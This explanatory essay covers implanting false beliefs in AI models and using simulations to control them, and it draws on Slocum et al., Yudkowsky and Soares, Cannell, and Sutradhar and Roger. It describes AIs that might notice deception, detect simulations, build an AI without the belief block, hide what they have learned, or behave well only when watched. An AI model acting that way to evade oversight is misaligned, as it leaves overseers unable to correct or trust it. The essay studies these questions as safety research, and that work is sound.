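Even so, most of the ignorance was real. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's errors in predicting short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The errors increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model with about 7 billion weights, whereas a modern model of similar size predicted events from different periods about equally well.

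Telling a modern model to forget is much less effective. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that asking a model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it knows, especially when the later knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect. For example, a model told the year is 1928 might never mention the Wall Street crash but still advise against buying shares.

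### Why a false belief might not last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the more intelligent an AI becomes, the harder it will be for developers to keep it believing something false. In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine developers who want an AI to believe the Earth is flat. The developers might succeed at first by choosing training data in which only flat-Earthers discuss the planet's shape. But the true shape affects how ships disappear over the horizon, how shadows fall and how the planets appear to move. To hide all the evidence, the developers would have to keep the AI from learning about trigonometry, tides and hurricanes, which would cripple it.

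They argue that the world is too complicated for a capable AI to make predictions by memorising an answer to every question, so it needs general methods for noticing when something doesn't fit and finding out why. Suppose it reads that the North Pole and two points on the equator are all about 10,000 km from each other. On a flat surface, a triangle with three equal sides has corners of 60 degrees, but travellers between these places would measure corners of 90 degrees. An AI that can design a bridge can notice the mismatch, and developers can't remove that ability without ruining its engineering.

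A small discrepancy can be enough to expose a false belief. In the nineteenth century, Newton's physics predicted almost everything correctly, but not a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which later helped Einstein show that the theory was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if developers could directly block the thought "the Earth is round", a clever enough AI might notice that something kept stopping it from reaching a conclusion, and might then build another AI without the block. They accept that people with a very deep understanding of minds could make a false belief last, but they don't expect anyone to have that understanding soon.

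The argument is convincing for facts with many observable consequences, but much less so for isolated ones. If developers taught an AI the wrong name for a nineteenth-century farmer's dog, the AI might never find anything that contradicted it. A wrong dose for a heart drug falls in between, since the AI could discover the error from pharmacology or from what happened to patients.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about aims. Getting around human overseers is often an effective way to achieve a goal, so they expect an AI that is good at removing obstacles to discover this, whatever aversions developers have trained into it. But this doesn't follow from the flat-Earth case alone, because evidence can contradict a belief that the Earth is flat but not an unwillingness to deceive people. An accountant can know that fraud would be profitable and still stay honest, because honesty is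 one of their aims. The argument about aims therefore depends on the AI having other goals that honesty would obstruct.

### How firmly today's models hold false beliefs

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models believe false facts researchers have taught them. They counted a belief as deep if the model used it in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally the same way as things it had learned normally.

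Researchers compared three ways of teaching 24 false facts to an open model with 70 billion weights. In the first, they stated the false fact persuasively in the prompt. In the second, they edited the weights that seemed to store the true fact. In the third, they wrote a detailed account of a world in which the false fact was true, generated 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, and fine-tuned the model on them along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact.

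One falsehood was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. They also told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another test, a second model argued against it over four turns of conversation.

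Editing the weights mostly failed to produce a coherent belief. Prompting changed what the model did in related tasks, but it often gave up the belief when challenged. Training on documents worked much better, though the results depended on how plausible the falsehood was:

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 | The belief survived challenges, and a classifier could not distinguish it from true beliefs |
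| An earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | The belief survived challenges, and the classifier missed three facts out of five |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | The belief mostly survived challenges, but the classifier could detect it |
| An absurdity | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square | The belief often failed under scrutiny, and the classifier could detect it |

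The classifier used the internal activity of a smaller model. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference in that activity doesn't prove the model disbelieves the claims. The classifier may have picked up something odd about the invented documents, where words such as "surprising" appeared more often than in ordinary text.

The model that learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers showed it a passage stating the law and asked what was wrong. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since the law of gravity is connected to far more of a model's knowledge than a golfer's contract is.

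Other results are harder to reconcile with it, because neither larger size nor longer reasoning reliably corrected the falsehoods. Larger models, up to 72 billion weights, believed them at least as strongly as smaller ones. The researchers also had a 32-billion-weight model reason for longer and check its knowledge for contradictions. It rarely changed its position while reasoning. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth if the falsehood was absurd and away from it if the falsehood was plausible.

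But these tests leave out most of what would expose a lie to a superintelligence. The longest reasoning Slocum and colleagues studied was 1,200 tokens, or about two pages, because beyond that the model began to repeat itself. The model also never tested its beliefs in the world, for example by baking a cake and seeing it burn. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not reward models for questioning their own beliefs, and that future training might. The evidence shows that plausible false beliefs can survive in today's models, including some fairly large ones, but not that they would survive in a system that spends months working in the world and checks its predictions against the results.

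In another experiment, the researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. In one version, they also listed which parts were false. The notices weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little effect on its belief in the others, even though the model could easily tell, when asked, that the documents were false. This agrees with the evidence that a warning before insecure code doesn't stop a model from learning to write it. A developer who trains a model on recorded human errors, such as doctors' wrong doses, and labels them as mistakes should therefore check that the model doesn't come to believe the doses are correct.

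### Hiding the training environment

Some people hope to control an AI by keeping it unsure whether it is still in a simulation. If misbehaving in a simulation would lead to correction, an AI that could never rule out being in one might always behave well.

The usual objection is that the real world differs from any simulation in ways an intelligent system could check. A simulation has less computing power than the world that runs it, so the AI could try a calculation too large for a simulation to run. The real world also contains a full explanation of how the AI and its developers came to exist, which a simulation may lack. For example, an agent in a simulated village might wonder why the signs are in English when nothing in the village's history could have produced the language.

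To fake the result of each check by altering the AI's memories, developers would have to recognise every check, including ones they had never thought of, and keep doing so as the AI grew more capable. If they understood its mind that well, they could probably use that understanding to align it and wouldn't need to deceive it.

Jacob Cannell, who proposed testing AIs in "simboxes", largely accepts this point about powerful systems. When a reader asked what would happen if an agent left the simulation and discovered that its mind was a physical object, he said that an AI powerful enough to worry about would probably be able to adjust. But his main plan is to use only a successful design in the real world, not the simulated agents or their memories. He also noted that people believed for centuries that mind and matter were separate, so an agent of human ability wouldn't automatically realise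 that it was a computation.

His reply makes the task much easier, because the deception has to fool only the agents being tested, and only until the tests end. One critic objected that the internet is full of information about computers and AI, so developers would need to create a new body of experience for the agents to learn from. Cannell answered that the agents would learn by living in the simulated world, and that early versions need not be much more complicated than the video game *Minecraft*. That would avoid some of talkie's problems with old books and modern footnotes. But more capable agents would be better at noticing flaws in the simulation, so the tests would be least reliable for a superintelligent design.

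### Limits that delay and limits that hold

An AI could stay ignorant of some facts however intelligent it became. A password chosen at random can't be deduced from other facts. An AI that guessed a trillion trillion times a second would still need about 5 million years, on average, to find a random string of 128 ones and zeros. It also couldn't recover the contents of a burnt letter that nobody remembers. Nor could it learn the result of a measurement nobody has made, as long as it had no way to make the measurement and couldn't calculate the result from other data.

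These limits depend on access as much as on training. Leaving a password out of the training data achieves nothing if the AI can read a note that contains it. The developers have to keep the AI away from the note, and from anyone who has seen it, for as long as the password must stay secret.

For theorems, methods that follow from general science, and false beliefs with visible consequences, however, leaving out the truth only delays its discovery. The delay depends on the AI's ability. A gap that a weak model can't fill might take a stronger one a month and a superintelligence an afternoon. Limiting the AI's capacity could prevent it from working things out, but an AI that limited would hardly be a superintelligence.

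Hiding the facts that are easiest to hide does little for safety. A password that a superintelligence can't guess may protect a particular machine, but it doesn't make the system better disposed towards people. The false beliefs that would restrain the system most are about its own situation, such as that someone is always watching or that escape is impossible, and it would gather evidence about that situation whenever it acted.

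Keeping an AI ignorant or deceived can be useful even if it only works for a while. If it works for a year, developers have a year to examine the AI's aims while it is less dangerous, and the AI is less help to an outside attacker during that time. But developers can't assume it will work permanently, and they may not know when it has stopped working, since an AI that has worked out the truth has no obvious need to tell them.

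### What happens when the AI finds out

If a deception is only temporary, developers have to consider what the AI will do when it discovers the truth. An AI that learns its developers lied about the shape of the Earth has good reason to doubt what else they told it, perhaps including the values they taught it. The developers may later need the AI to believe that a shutdown is temporary, or that they will not punish it for reporting its own mistakes, and it would have little reason to trust either promise from people who had lied to it.

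There is still a serious case for deceiving AIs in tests. Developers can't give an AI control of a real power grid to find out whether it would sabotage the grid. If they use a fake grid and the AI knows it's fake, the AI may behave well only because people are watching. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes teaching a model that it is not in a test as one way around this problem. Researchers also implant false beliefs to create models with known faults, so they can check whether their methods would detect those faults.

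Training a separate model for every falsehood is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger tried to make one model that would believe anything placed in a special part of its prompt. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, putting a statement of the relevant fact before each document. When they gave it new falsehoods and asked simple questions, it treated the falsehoods as its own knowledge 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. It gave up these beliefs more readily under pressure than models trained on documents about a single falsehood.

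The method isn't yet very useful for safety testing. In early trials it didn't improve the tests, partly because models this small often acted as if ordinary test scenarios were real anyway. The researchers also rewarded the model for not mentioning that a fact came from its prompt. This raised its scores, but the researchers acknowledge that it made the scores harder to trust, since the model might have learned to hide its source without believing the fact more deeply.

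Companies already deceive their own employees in a similar way when they send fake phishing emails to see who clicks. Most employees accept this because they know the company does it and why, and because nothing important depends on the lie. They would react differently if the company lied about their pay. A developer could likewise tell its AIs that some tests will contain false information, keep those falsehoods out of the versions it releases, and never lie about commitments, such as what will happen to an AI that reports a problem.

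Restricting falsehoods to test versions would also have a practical benefit. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about one falsehood became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the shared model kept most of that ability.

This exception has drawbacks even if developers keep to it. Suppose an AI knows that developers stage 99 emergencies for every real one. If nothing distinguishes a real emergency from the staged ones, the AI should be 99% sure that it is another test. It might then behave carelessly because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or do whatever it thinks the testers want to see. Tests that depend on deception also become less informative once the AI expects them.

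So far, knowing how developers implant false beliefs doesn't seem to make models harder to deceive. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of an Anthropic blog post that explained how to implant false beliefs with invented documents, then used that method on the same models. The models believed the false facts as readily as before. A superintelligence might make better use of this information, and would probably have access to it, because researchers publish their methods. Developers could filter those papers out of its training data, but it could later find them and learn that someone had removed them.
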